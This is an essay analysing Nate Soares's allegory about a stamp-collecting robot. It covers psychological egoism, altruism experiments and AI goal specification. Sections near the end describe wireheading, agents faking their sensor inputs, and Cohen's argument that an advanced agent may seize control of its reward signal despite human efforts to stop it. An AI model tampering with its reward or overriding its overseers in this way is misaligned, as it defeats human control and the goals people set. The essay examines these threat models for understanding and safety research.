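# Nate Soares's "The Stamp Collector": can an agent want things outside its own head?

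## The robot, the philosophers and the claim that people only seek pleasure

*The Stamp Collector* (2015), by Nate Soares, is a short allegory about a robot that collects stamps and some philosophers who talk themselves out of believing that it does. Soares was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He published the piece on his blog, Minding Our Way, on 26 April 2015. He linked to it from the forum LessWrong almost immediately and reposted the full text there on 1 May, according to the archive on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum.

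Soares wrote "The Stamp Collector" as self-help rather than AI research. It is the second essay in a series on replacing guilt as a motive, and the table of contents at Minding Our Way lists it under "Fighting for something". *Replacing guilt* (2015), posted under his LessWrong username, So8res, opened the series by describing the vague guilt of someone who has played video games all day and suspects there must be more to life. He found this guilt mostly in people who believe that humans only ever do what they want, or that there is no such thing as altruism. The allegory is his answer to them. On LessWrong he described it as a reminder that people are allowed to care about the outer world. One commenter there asked whether the post was about psychology or AI.

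The robot is nonetheless an agent in the sense AI researchers use, because it chooses actions by what it expects them to bring about. It bases those expectations on a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how its actions would change them. It also has a stamp counter, a place in its memory that records how many stamps it has. Soares gives it no reward signal, the number engineers use in reinforcement learning to adjust a system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. But his philosophers in effect expect the robot to wirehead, which means raising its own reward or internal measure of success directly, without achieving what that number was meant to measure.

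### Three offers

At first, the philosophers know the robot only by its choices. They name it the stamp collector because it takes the option that leads to the most stamps in its inventory, whatever trinkets they put in front of it. It ignores dice, bottle caps, aluminum cans and twigs unless it predicts that it can trade them for stamps in the next turn or two.

Then they discover computers, and work out that the robot is a program running on a processor in its head. The program is too complicated for them to follow, but they can tell that it builds its picture of the world from a few sensors on its eyes and inside its inventory. This bothers one of them. If the robot only has a model in its head, how can it be maximizing the stamps in its real inventory, which is outside its head? Another philosopher agrees that it can't and concludes that it must be maximizing its stamp counter. They are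 pleased with this answer and stop wondering how the robot works.

Soares replies that the robot has no more "true access" to its counter than to its stamps. He takes it to be a world-directed robot, which picks the action it predicts will leave it with the most real stamps. He grants that somebody could build the machine the philosophers describe, a counter-directed robot, which picks the action it predicts will leave the highest number in its stamp counter. The two robots would behave alike as long as the counter and the inventory agreed. To tell them apart, someone has to make the counter and the inventory disagree. The narrator can do this because he has found a way to raise the counter, though he cannot read it.

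He offers the robot one stamp, or no stamp and ten added to the counter. A philosopher says that of course it will take the ten. The robot takes the stamp. The philosopher decides that refusing to let anyone tamper with the counter must have a "stampyness" worth more than ten stamps, where stampyness is the robot's internal measure of how much an action would increase its counter.

Next the narrator offers the robot a choice between one stamp and increasing the counter by a number too large to write out (the Ackermann function applied to Graham's number). The robot takes the stamp. The philosophers infer that the stampyness the robot gets from refusing depends on how much stampyness it turns down, and that it must be very happy to have had such a compelling offer to refuse.

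Finally he offers the robot a choice between one stamp and having its counter set to the maximum. The robot takes the stamp before he finishes the sentence. The philosophers then propose that the robot has a second counter for "micro-stampyness", which it receives the instant it selects an action, before anyone can interfere.

The philosophers' prediction that the robot would take the ten was testable, and it failed. A hidden bonus for refusing could still explain the first refusal, and anyone able to read the counter could check for it. After the second offer, the bonus has to grow with whatever the robot turns down. The third offer rules out even that explanation, because the philosophers defined stampyness as an increase in the counter, and no bonus can push a counter past its maximum. So they invent another counter, and their only evidence for it is the choice they want it to explain.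 If someone found such a counter in the machine and read it independently, that would be a discovery. But the philosophers would have said the same thing whatever the robot did, so they can no longer predict what it will do next.

### From stamps to pleasure

In the second story, the philosophers meet human beings. For the first few weeks, the humans eat good food, have sex, and earn money to spend on later pleasures, so the philosophers conclude that humans are pleasure-maximizers. When one human gives a lot of money to charity, the philosophers think for a few minutes and decide that the pleasure of giving must have outweighed the pleasure of spending. Then a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child. The philosophers are stunned. Eventually one starts to explain that the immediate micro-pleasure of choosing that action must have outweighed something, but Soares cuts the explanation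 off mid-sentence.

"The Stamp Collector" argues against psychological egoism, the claim that every human action ultimately aims at the actor's own good. When that good is pleasure, philosophers call the claim psychological hedonism. Because the claim is about ultimate aims, an egoist can admit that the mother wants her child to live, as long as she wants it as a means to something for herself. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, Joshua May names Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham as arguably the only major philosophers to hold the view explicitly, though it has been a background assumption in psychology and economics. He also retells an anecdote about Abraham Lincoln, who was supposedly arguing that everyone is self-interested when he stopped to rescue some drowning piglets. When challenged, Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if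 he had left them. His peace of mind, like the mother's micro-pleasure, is offered as the selfish motive behind a seemingly selfless act.

Soares mentions two ways people arrive at egoism. One is to reason that because our minds are inside our heads, we can only care about what is in there too. The philosophers reason the same way about the robot, with its counter in place of pleasure. The other is to say that people only ever do what they want to.

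That remark confuses the claim that I act on my own desires with the claim that my desires are about me. The first seems true, since it is hard to see whose desires I would act on if not my own, but it doesn't establish what I desire. The mother's wish for her child to live, for example, is her own desire, but it is about the child.

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made the point in a sermon published in 1726. He wrote that "every particular affection, even the love of our neighbor, is as really our own" as self-love is (the text is from Project Canterbury, an online archive of Anglican writings). If we call an affection self-love merely because it belongs to the person who has it, then by that definition no creature can act from anything but self-love. Elsewhere in his series, Soares similarly complains that if "want" covers whatever people do, he needs new words to distinguish stargazing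 for fun from donating to charity.

Two soldiers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) show the problem with talking that way. One throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him, while the other pushes someone else onto it to save himself. Both do what they most want, so if self-interest just means getting what you want, they are equally selfish.

### Butler's stone

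Butler also gave a positive argument that people want things other than pleasure. Eating food gives us pleasure and swallowing a stone does not, because we have an appetite for food and none for stones. Since the pleasure depends on our already having an appetite that the food suits, Butler concluded that the appetite is for the food itself and the pleasure comes from getting it. Similarly, if giving to charity left the donor in Soares's story with a warm glow, that is some evidence that she already cared what happened to the people she helped.

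Butler's argument is some evidence against egoism, but not a proof. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, whose objection May reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that it leaves open where the appetite comes from. A person might ultimately desire pleasure, therefore desire food, therefore eat, and therefore feel pleasure. That chain includes every step Butler described, but it starts with a desire for pleasure, as the egoist claims. Like May, I think Butler has a formidable objection to the argument that pleasure must have been the point of an action because it followed the action, but he does not refute egoism itself.

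Finding a thought pleasant is also different from aiming at pleasure. A thought experiment from elsewhere in Soares's series helps to show the difference. You live alone in the woods with an old dog you raised from a puppy. A psychologist offers you a dollar to let him shoot the dog. Afterwards he will erase your memory of the deal and alter your perceptions, so that you go on seeing and believing exactly what you would have if the dog had lived. Soares says that most people refuse. He cites no survey, but his guess isn't surprising.

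This is the human version of the offer to raise the counter. The egoist can reply that agreeing to the deal would feel horrible at the moment of choice, and it probably would. The horror may even be part of why people refuse. But a person whose aim was to escape the horror should welcome the deal's erasure of the memory. The person who refuses wants the dog to live. Even if people always go with whichever thought is least painful at the time, that would be a theory of how the brain makes choices, and one person would still be aiming at the dog's survival and another at a dollar.

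### What people do when they can walk away

The robot's refusals show that an agent working from a model in its head can coherently aim at something outside its head, and the philosophers' replies show how an explanation becomes empty. Neither shows how many people are like the robot, or how often, because Soares decides what the robot picks and could as easily have written a story in which it took the ten.

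Some forms of egoism, however, do make testable claims. Suppose an egoist says that the mother jumped because she expected a lifetime of unbearable guilt if she didn't. This is a real hypothesis, because it implies that she would have taken an easier way to avoid the guilt if she had one. The social psychologist C. Daniel Batson spent about four decades, with various colleagues, putting people in roughly that kind of situation.

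The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a 1981 experiment in which students watched what they thought was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine was an accomplice and the video was a scripted recording. After two trials she said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked whether the student watching would take her place.

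To raise or lower empathy, Batson's team showed each student a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, with values and interests either very like or very unlike the student's own. To vary the ease of escape, they told some students that if they declined to take the shocks they would have to watch eight more trials, and told others that they could leave. If people help to stop their own distress at the sight of suffering, most of those who can leave should do so, however much empathy they feel. If empathy makes them want Elaine's suffering to end, leaving won't satisfy that desire. The shares of students who agreed to take the shocks were as follows.

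| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Had to keep watching | 64% | 82% |

The students who felt little for Elaine behaved rather like counter-directed robots. When they had an easy way to stop feeling bad, most of them took it. The students who felt more for her helped at about the same high rate whether or not they could easily leave. Batson's group found this pattern in several further experiments, but not in one where the team told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Then even people who reported a good deal of empathy tended to leave when they could. That fits the idea that a desire to help is one desire among others, and that other desires can outweigh it.

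An egoist can reasonably reply to the Elaine experiment that students who left the room would stop seeing Elaine but might keep thinking about her. If high-empathy students expected to stay troubled, helping was still their easiest way to feel better. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easy people believed it would be to stop thinking about the victim. Even when people believed it would be easy, those who felt more empathy were still more likely to help.

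Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people help because of a sense of oneness with the other person, which goes along with empathy, rather than because of empathy itself. If I help you because I have stopped distinguishing you from me, this hardly counts as altruism. But they measured oneness by asking people to choose among pairs of overlapping circles and to rate how readily they would use the word "we". Somebody can feel close to a friend on both measures without believing that the two of them are one person. Batson's group also repeated the work with what they considered better methods, and found that empathy did matter.

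A preregistered online replication with 680 people, by William McAuliffe and colleagues in 2018, supported the link between empathy and helping. It also raised a doubt about a standard technique that the Elaine experiment didn't use, in which psychologists tell one group to imagine how the victim feels and another to stay objective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, McAuliffe's evidence suggests that the first instruction may do little to raise empathy, and that the difference between the groups comes from the second instruction lowering it.

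Philosophers differ on what Batson's experiments show as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism calls them very bad news for psychological egoism. Its entry on empirical approaches is more cautious about Batson's conclusion that altruism exists, because people might also help out of habit, or from an ultimate desire to follow a moral principle or a social norm. Those alternatives would count against egoism just as altruism does, but would leave open whether anyone ultimately desires another person's welfare.

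Soares's central claim, that an agent can want things outside its own head, is weaker than the claim that people are altruistic. A robot that wants stamps is not being kind to anybody. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman whose ultimate desire is for a chimpanzees' tea party to be held in a cathedral, possibly after his own death, and this man too cares about something outside his head. Showing that the mother and the donor act altruistically takes evidence about people, and Batson provides reasonably good evidence that some helping is not a way of managing one's own feelings.

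How much helping is altruistic is a separate question. Batson (2009), replying to comments on his work, wrote that "clearly, much helping is not altruistically motivated". Gregory Kavka's "predominant egoism" goes further, holding that people act unselfishly only rarely, and mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or for family, friends and favourite causes. That view is consistent with everything in "The Stamp Collector".

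### Signalling and evolution

Some LessWrong commenters wanted a deeper explanation than "it wants stamps". One asked why the robot wants them, and suggested that somebody who wanted stamps might have built it to collect them. That could well be how the robot came to exist, but it would not mean that the robot's aim is to please its builder.

Another commenter accepted that altruism exists but thought evolution explained it better. The commenter argued that evolution maximizes the chance of spreading genes, so humans are still best modelled as maximizing an internal counter. This confuses the cause of a desire with its object. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, May gives the example of thirst. We may have it only because it helped our ancestors to pass on their genes, but a thirsty person wants water. He also borrows William James's example of a steamship, which burns coal all the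 way across the ocean even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage. The step to an internal counter is also odd because copies of one's genes in future generations are outside one's head.

Sober and Wilson thought that evolution, if anything, favours the mother's direct concern for her child. A parent who helps only to relieve her own distress must notice the child's trouble, be pained by it, and believe that helping is the best way to stop the pain. If any of these steps fails, she won't help. Fewer steps can fail if she simply wants the child to be well. This is suggestive, but nobody knows how strong either mechanism would be, and a strong indirect motive could produce more care than a weak direct one.

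The same commenter explained charity as a way to signal that you have money to spare, and noted that people give more when someone is watching. If this is about why humans evolved to be generous, it is another claim about causes, and the reply about thirst applies. But it could also be about what donors want, which would make it a real egoist hypothesis. The extra giving in front of an audience is evidence that reputation motivates people to some extent, but we can't infer much from it about why people give when unwatched.

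Batson and colleagues tested something close to this in 1986. Students read notes from a lonely first-year student, Janet, and then unexpectedly had the chance to volunteer to spend time with her. In one condition, the team used sealed envelopes and anonymous questionnaires so that nobody would know if a student who had read about Janet's loneliness turned her down. Even then, high-empathy students offered more of their time than low-empathy students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people believe in a God who sees everything and punishes the unkind, and that no one has systematically tested whether this belief accounts for the results.

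## How a robot can aim at real stamps and not at its counter

To the robot's program, the counter is one more physical thing, a pattern in a memory chip. The program relies on hardware to read the counter and to change it, and either operation can go wrong, just as a sensor can miscount stamps or an arm can drop one. The philosophers think the robot can reach its counter but not its inventory, which Soares calls the homunculus error. A homunculus is an imaginary little person inside the head who watches the screens and pulls the levers. If the robot had one, it might read the counter directly and learn about the stamps only secondhand, but the robot has only a program.

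*Embedded Agency* (2019) informally surveys why it is hard to formalize good reasoning for agents that are part of the world they act on. It similarly argues that such agents have to reason about themselves as physical systems with parts that can change. The robot's counter is one such part, since Soares's narrator can alter it from outside.

The robot can read a register faster and more reliably than it can count stamps through a sensor, but that difference of degree doesn't settle what it can aim at. The philosophers also have a problem with time, because to choose an action for the sake of its counter, the robot has to predict what the counter will hold afterwards. That future number is no more in its head now than the future stamps are. If an agent could aim only at what is already in its head, it couldn't aim at a higher counter either.

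Soares also complains that the philosophers explain choosing by more choosing. They wondered how the robot picks actions that lead to more stamps, and answered that it picks actions that raise its counter. That answer makes a testable prediction, but it doesn't explain how the robot chooses anything. Soares compares it to explaining a red wall by saying that it consists of tiny red atoms. A LessWrong commenter objected that such explanations have to stop somewhere, and asked what matter is made of. That may be fair about matter, but a programmer can break choosing down into steps that involve no choosing.

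### The decision procedure

Soares's own explanation is a program that goes through these steps:

1. Read the sensors.
2. Update the world model, including its estimate of the stamps in the inventory.
3. List the available actions.
4. Use the model to predict the result of each action.
5. Count the stamps in the inventory in each predicted result.
6. Carry out the action with the highest count.

The last step only compares numbers, which a pocket calculator can do. Soares describes the procedure in words and leaves out uncertainty. With probabilities added, the robot chooses the action

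$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, N(s)$$

Here *P*(*s* | *a*) is the probability, according to the robot's model, that the world ends up in state *s* if the robot takes action *a*, and *N*(*s*) is the number of real stamps in its inventory in that state. Suppose the robot can have one stamp now, or a bottle cap that it has a 60% chance of trading for two stamps next turn. The bottle cap leads to an expected 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 stamps, so the robot takes it.

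Replacing *N*(*s*) with *C*(*s*), the number in the counter in state *s*, gives the counter-directed robot. Both robots do their arithmetic inside their heads and can use the same world model, but one predicts the number of stamps and the other predicts the number in its counter. A prediction made inside the robot's head can still be about stamps outside it, just as a weather forecast printed on paper is about rain.

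The robot picks the action with the highest sum, but it doesn't rate actions by how they would change its sums. So the sum isn't "micro-stampyness", as the philosophers might argue, even though it is a number in the robot's head. Suppose the robot could rewrite its own model so that from tomorrow it believed it had a million stamps. Tomorrow's sums would be enormous, but today's model predicts that the inventory would hold no more stamps, so those sums don't raise the action's rating today.

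### Stamps, sensor and counter

The robot also has a sensor in its inventory, and the sensor's reading, *S*, could stand in for the stamps just as the counter could. We can suppose that the counter normally records *S*. The following example, which isn't from Soares, shows how the number of real stamps, *S*, and the counter's value can differ. The robot can take one real stamp, show its sensor five fake stamps, or edit its counter to add ten.

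| Option | Real stamps (*N*) | Sensor reading (*S*) | Counter (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a real stamp | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Show the sensor fake stamps | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| Edit the counter | 0 | 0 | +10 |

A robot that maximizes *N* takes the real stamp, one that maximizes *S* shows its sensor the fakes, and one that maximizes *C* edits the counter. If nobody tampers with anything, the three quantities rise and fall together, so the three robots act alike.

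The example assumes that each robot predicts the results correctly. A robot that maximizes *N* may also take the fakes if it mistakes them for real stamps, but it will stop once it finds out. A robot that maximizes *S* will keep taking them even after it finds out.

In Soares's story, all three of the narrator's offers involve tampering with the counter but not the sensor. A robot that maximizes *S* would have refused them all, because editing the counter wouldn't raise the sensor reading the way getting a stamp would. So the refusals are good evidence that the robot is not counter-directed, but they don't show that it wants real stamps. To test that, the narrator would also have had to offer it fakes that would fool its sensor, and tell it that they were fakes.

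### Is the counter-directed robot more complicated?

Soares says that the hypothesis that the robot aims at its counter is strictly more complicated than the hypothesis that it aims at real stamps, and that we should penalize it for that. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a standard way to set such a penalty, from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction. A hypothesis that takes *n* bits to write as a program gets a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight.

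His reason seems to be that both programs predict how the world will change, but the counter-directed one must also predict how that change will affect a place in memory. This is right if the robot predicts its counter by first predicting the stamps. But it could instead learn which actions tend to raise the number in a register, without having any notion of a stamp. The counter-directed goal is also easier to write down, because the engineer needs only the register's address. To specify "real stamps in the inventory", the engineer has to decide whether to count forgeries, torn stamps and stamps still stuck to envelopes. Even under Solomonoff's rule, a program's length depends on the language it is written in.

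Which design is simpler depends on what the robot's world model already contains, so "strictly" is too strong. Soares doesn't need the claim, because the robot's refusals are evidence against the counter-directed design however simple that design is.

### Making the goal refer to stamps

A LessWrong commenter raised the more serious objection that, for AI, Soares was glossing over the unfinished work of designing algorithms whose goals correspond to the world and not just to the agent's model of it.

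Somebody has to write the function *N*(*s*) in the formula, which takes a state *s* of the robot's model and returns the number of real stamps in it. If an engineer built the model by hand, with an entry for stamps in the inventory, the function can look up that entry. If the robot learned its model from experience, the model may consist of unlabelled numbers, and the engineer may have no idea which of them stand for stamps.

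Soares had already addressed this problem in a technical paper on world-models, which his institute, MIRI, announced in *New report* on 22 January 2015, three months before "The Stamp Collector". The paper examines AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward reaches it as part of its observations, so it resembles the robot that maximizes *S*. Soares imagines an agent that gets reward whenever smiling human faces appear in its video input. If it is good enough at getting reward, it will very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. He concludes that to judge how well an agent achieves a goal, we have to look at what happens in the world as well as at what the agent observes.

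He then takes the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which sounds objective. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent's model is some program that reproduces its observations, and it is unclear where in that program the carbon atoms are. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two obstacles. We might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or we might know exactly and still be unable to find them in the agent's model.

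An agent can also lose track of its goal by learning more physics. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that has a goal that depends on the movement of atoms and then adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms. He calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things a model contains.

De Blanc worked out a very small case to see how an agent might keep its goal when its model of the world changes. The agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then discovers that there are five. Its old goal assigned values to the four old squares and none to the new ones. De Blanc wrote a program to search for the translation between the two models that best preserved the effects of moving left or right and what the agent would see. The best translation from ten runs matched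 each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. Four years later, Soares still considered the problem open. De Blanc also noted that the problem can be avoided by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, as Hutter does, because those stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about physics. He found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. Similarly, the robot that maximizes *S* is easier to specify than the one that maximizes *N* because its goal is defined in terms of its inputs, but *S* is only a proxy for *N*.

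The commenter was therefore right that "The Stamp Collector" skips the hard part of building such a robot. But that doesn't show a robot can't aim at things outside its head. If an engineer got *N* slightly wrong, the robot might collect postcards instead, which are also outside its head.

### A robot that has to learn its goal

An engineer who can't write down *N* might try to build a robot that learns it. Daniel Dewey proposed such agents in *Learning What to Value* (2011) and called them value learners. He objected that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, which is not what people want from them. A value learner starts out unsure of its utility function, which rates how good each outcome is (*N* is one example). It treats some of its experience as evidence about that function.

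*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's proposal, explains how such an agent chooses. It considers every possible future history of its observations and actions. It scores each history with all the candidate utility functions, giving more weight to those that the history would make more probable, and picks the action with the highest expected score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

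A stamp robot of this kind might start out 70% confident that its makers want genuine stamps and 30% confident that any stamp-like paper will do, then revise those figures as the makers react to what it brings them. The engineer no longer has to define a stamp, but must decide what counts as evidence about the utility function.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealized agent that learns about its goal from its observations. It shows that the agent can never distinguish a message from what the message is about. If people send the agent a large reward to indicate that they like something about the world, it may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

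Michael Cohen explained the result with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between zero and one that truthfully reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and gives it to the agent as a reward. The agent can explain its rewards in at least two ways. On what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal model, it equals the number in the camera image. Both models fit every reward so far. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the distal model.

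The people who set up the box would say that using the paper was cheating, but they can only tell the agent this by sending it another signal. Cohen considers a button that means "this reward doesn't count". The agent can account for this signal by supposing that the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button.

In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions he and his coauthors need to conclude that this ambiguity leads to a dangerous agent. Under the first four, the agent tests the two models and favors the signal. The other two imply that it can take control of the signal even if people try to stop it.

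| What a sufficiently advanced agent does | Where this might fail |
|---|---|
| 1. Forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that an agent can do well without thinking about reward |
| 2. Weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them | A "pessimistic" agent that Cohen designed to avoid this |
| 3. Has no large bias against the proximal model | A program that has only ever seen chess boards |
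| 4. Can test the two models cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5. Can probably achieve anything that we have no theoretical reason to rule out, given enough possible actions | An agent in a sealed room with its operator |
| 6. Can beat a weaker player in any game that it is possible to win | An agent that is not yet advanced enough to outwit people |

Soares's intuition about complexity holds up for the chess program. "Reward comes from winning" is much simpler than "reward comes from a memory cell in a computer that keeps track of who won". Cohen thinks this advantage shrinks once an agent has to model cameras and computers anyway to do its job. He is comparing an agent's hypotheses about its reward, while Soares was comparing onlookers' hypotheses about a robot, but in both cases the relative complexity of the hypotheses depends on what the model already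 contains.

The result doesn't apply to the world-directed robot, because that robot doesn't have to learn what its goal is. Its decision rule already contains *N*, and it uses its sensors only to find out how many stamps it has. It predicts that holding a picture of stamps up to its sensor would raise the reading without adding to its inventory, so it has no reason to do it. Cohen says something similar about people when he discusses why most of us don't devote our lives to chasing dopamine. He thinks we are born with many of our goals, and if so, there is no signal about those goals for us to tamper with.

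Dewey's value learner is more vulnerable to Cohen's argument, since it does learn its goal from evidence. It could avoid the problem if its rule for evidence gave almost no weight to the idea that its makers want the signal itself. This would deliberately break Cohen's third assumption. On the podcast, Cohen said he would like people to work out whether approaches like this are reasonable.

Some commenters on Cohen's essay doubted that an agent which learns from reward must also pursue it, and Alex Turner disputes the same claim about training in general. Cohen's main example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games and must work out from the score what counts as success in each one. Cohen argued that if the agent then pursues success as the score defines it, it is deliberately optimizing reward, whatever its deeper reasons. One commenter answered that such a player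 might still not want points from cheating. This is a good reply, because the honest player and the reward maximizer, like the three stamp robots, would behave alike until somebody offered them a way to cheat.

Cohen also criticizes a design that Everitt and colleagues analysed in 2021, in which the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function. Such an agent has no reason to rewrite the function, much as a robot that maximizes *S* has no reason to edit its counter. But it can still gain by feeding the function false inputs, which is like showing the sensor fake stamps. Everitt's group proposed a remedy for this too, but Cohen objects that it works only in a known environment, so engineers would have to give the agent a perfect model of the world, and nobody knows how to write one. The world-directed robot doesn't need a perfect model because it can learn how the world works,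 but its engineers must be able to find the stamps in what it has learned.

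## What the story adds to the case that intelligence does not fix goals

The robot's decision procedure keeps the world model separate from the goal. An engineer could replace *N*(*s*), the number of stamps in a predicted outcome, with the number of bottle caps without changing the rest of the program. A more accurate world model would then get the robot more bottle caps instead of more stamps. This is a small example of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence can have more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake.

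The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named this idea the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles, on which each point is a possible agent. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating digits of pi forever.

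Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. One objection in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals* is that Bostrom's thesis fails because some goals don't fit into a simple world model. That refutes the claim that any agent can have any goal, but Bostrom's qualifier "more or less" already allows for such cases.

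The thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent machine a particular goal. It also doesn't establish which goals the machines people build will have. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from the possibility claim to the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. Even if intelligent agents could have any goal, most might still have similar ones.

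In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis than Bostrom's. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. He then argues that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal, and he extends this claim to any superintelligence that humans could build, directly or indirectly.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* makes a stronger claim than Bostrom does, that an intelligent agent can pursue a goal with no difficulty beyond that of computing the goal. Suppose an alien credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for plans that produce more. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same reasoning without the alien's offer, using the stamp robot's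 program with a different *N*.

### Three stamp collectors

Stamps are a common example in this debate, but most people who mention a stamp collector don't seem to mean the robot in Soares's story. The computer scientist Nick Hay described a different stamp collector in "The Stamp Collecting Device", which is quoted at length in the Lifeboat Foundation's profile of him, *Nick J. Hay, M.S*. In Hay's version, a stamp enthusiast connects a device to the internet for one year. For every possible sequence of packets (the small bundles of data that computers exchange), the device predicts the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected. Then it sends the sequence that leads to the most stamps.

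Nobody could run this search, because a single packet of 125 bytes can take 2<sup>1000</sup> forms, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the design is exact enough to settle questions about what the device would do, such as whether it would realize that its owner never meant it to infect the internet, or whether it would be satisfied with 170,000 stamps. Hay answers that the device doesn't ask itself questions. It just selects the output that leads to the most stamps, and the world ends up filled with them.

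Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, presented a "deadly stamp collector" in an episode of the YouTube series Computerphile. According to TheTVDB's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020), the episode came out on 17 June 2015, less than two months after Soares's story. Miles used the stamp collector again in a later video on the orthogonality thesis. His design is the same as Hay's, so he may well have taken it from Hay, but there seems to be no published confirmation.

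| | Hay's device | Soares's robot | Miles's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it chooses between | Sequences of internet packets | Offers of trinkets | Combinations of internet packets |
| What it counts | Stamps collected in the predicted final state | Stamps in its predicted inventory | Stamps that would result |
| What happens | Stamps fill the world | It refuses to trade a stamp for a higher counter | It turns the world into stamps |
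| What the author uses it to argue | We shouldn't understand such a device by analogy with humans | An agent can want things outside its head | A highly intelligent agent can have a goal that seems silly to us |

All three machines rank their options by how many stamps they predict each will produce. Hay and Miles assume that a machine can aim at stamps, which Soares's philosophers deny.

Few people, if any, seem to have cited Soares's story by name in an argument about orthogonality. Aram Panasenco uses a stamp collector to illustrate the thesis in *Paperclip Maximizer vs Stamp Collector*, but mentions Miles and not Soares. Miles doesn't mention the story in his own video on orthogonality.

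### Miles's argument

Miles was answering viewers who said that a machine that turned the world into stamps would be stupid, or that a superintelligence would be better than us at moral reasoning and so would behave well. He starts from David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. For example, if it is snowing and you will freeze to death without a coat, it doesn't follow that you ought to wear one unless we add that you ought to stay alive.

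Miles defines intelligence as the ability to choose actions that achieve one's goals, which depends on answering "is" questions, such as what would happen if I did this. Actions are stupid only relative to a goal. Going out in the snow without a coat is stupid if you want to stay warm, but it may be sensible if you have just come out of a sauna. A goal pursued as a means can also be stupid, such as finding a pogo stick in order to reach a distant town. But Miles says that a final goal can't be stupid, because there is no further goal to judge it against. Collecting stamps seems stupid to us because it does little for anything we want, and the stamp collector would think the same of our concerns because they produce few stamps.

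Hume argued that no "ought" follows logically from an "is" alone. That doesn't show that a machine could learn everything there is to know and still want stamps, because orthogonality is a claim about how minds can work. Learning new facts sometimes changes what people want, whether or not the facts logically support the change.

Miles makes a better argument when he asks how good the device would have to get at predicting stamps before it stopped caring about them and started caring about feeding the hungry. In Hay's program, as in Soares's, better predictions change the numbers the program compares but not what it counts.

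### The objection that Soares answers

Miles's viewers thought that a machine that was intelligent enough would want something better than stamps. The philosophers in Soares's story think that no machine can want stamps, because it can only want a high number in its own memory. If that were true, all machines would have the same final goal. A stamp machine and a paperclip machine would both want a high number, and making stamps or paperclips would just be different ways of getting it.

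The two machines would still behave differently as long as neither could edit its counter. But a more intelligent machine is more likely to find a way to edit it. The stamp machine would then stop pursuing stamps, and the paperclip machine would stop pursuing paperclips. Intelligence would largely determine what machines ended up doing, though not because they had learned anything about morality.

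Soares answers by pointing to the robot's decision procedure. Under that procedure, greater intelligence only makes the robot better at predicting that raising its counter would bring it no stamps.

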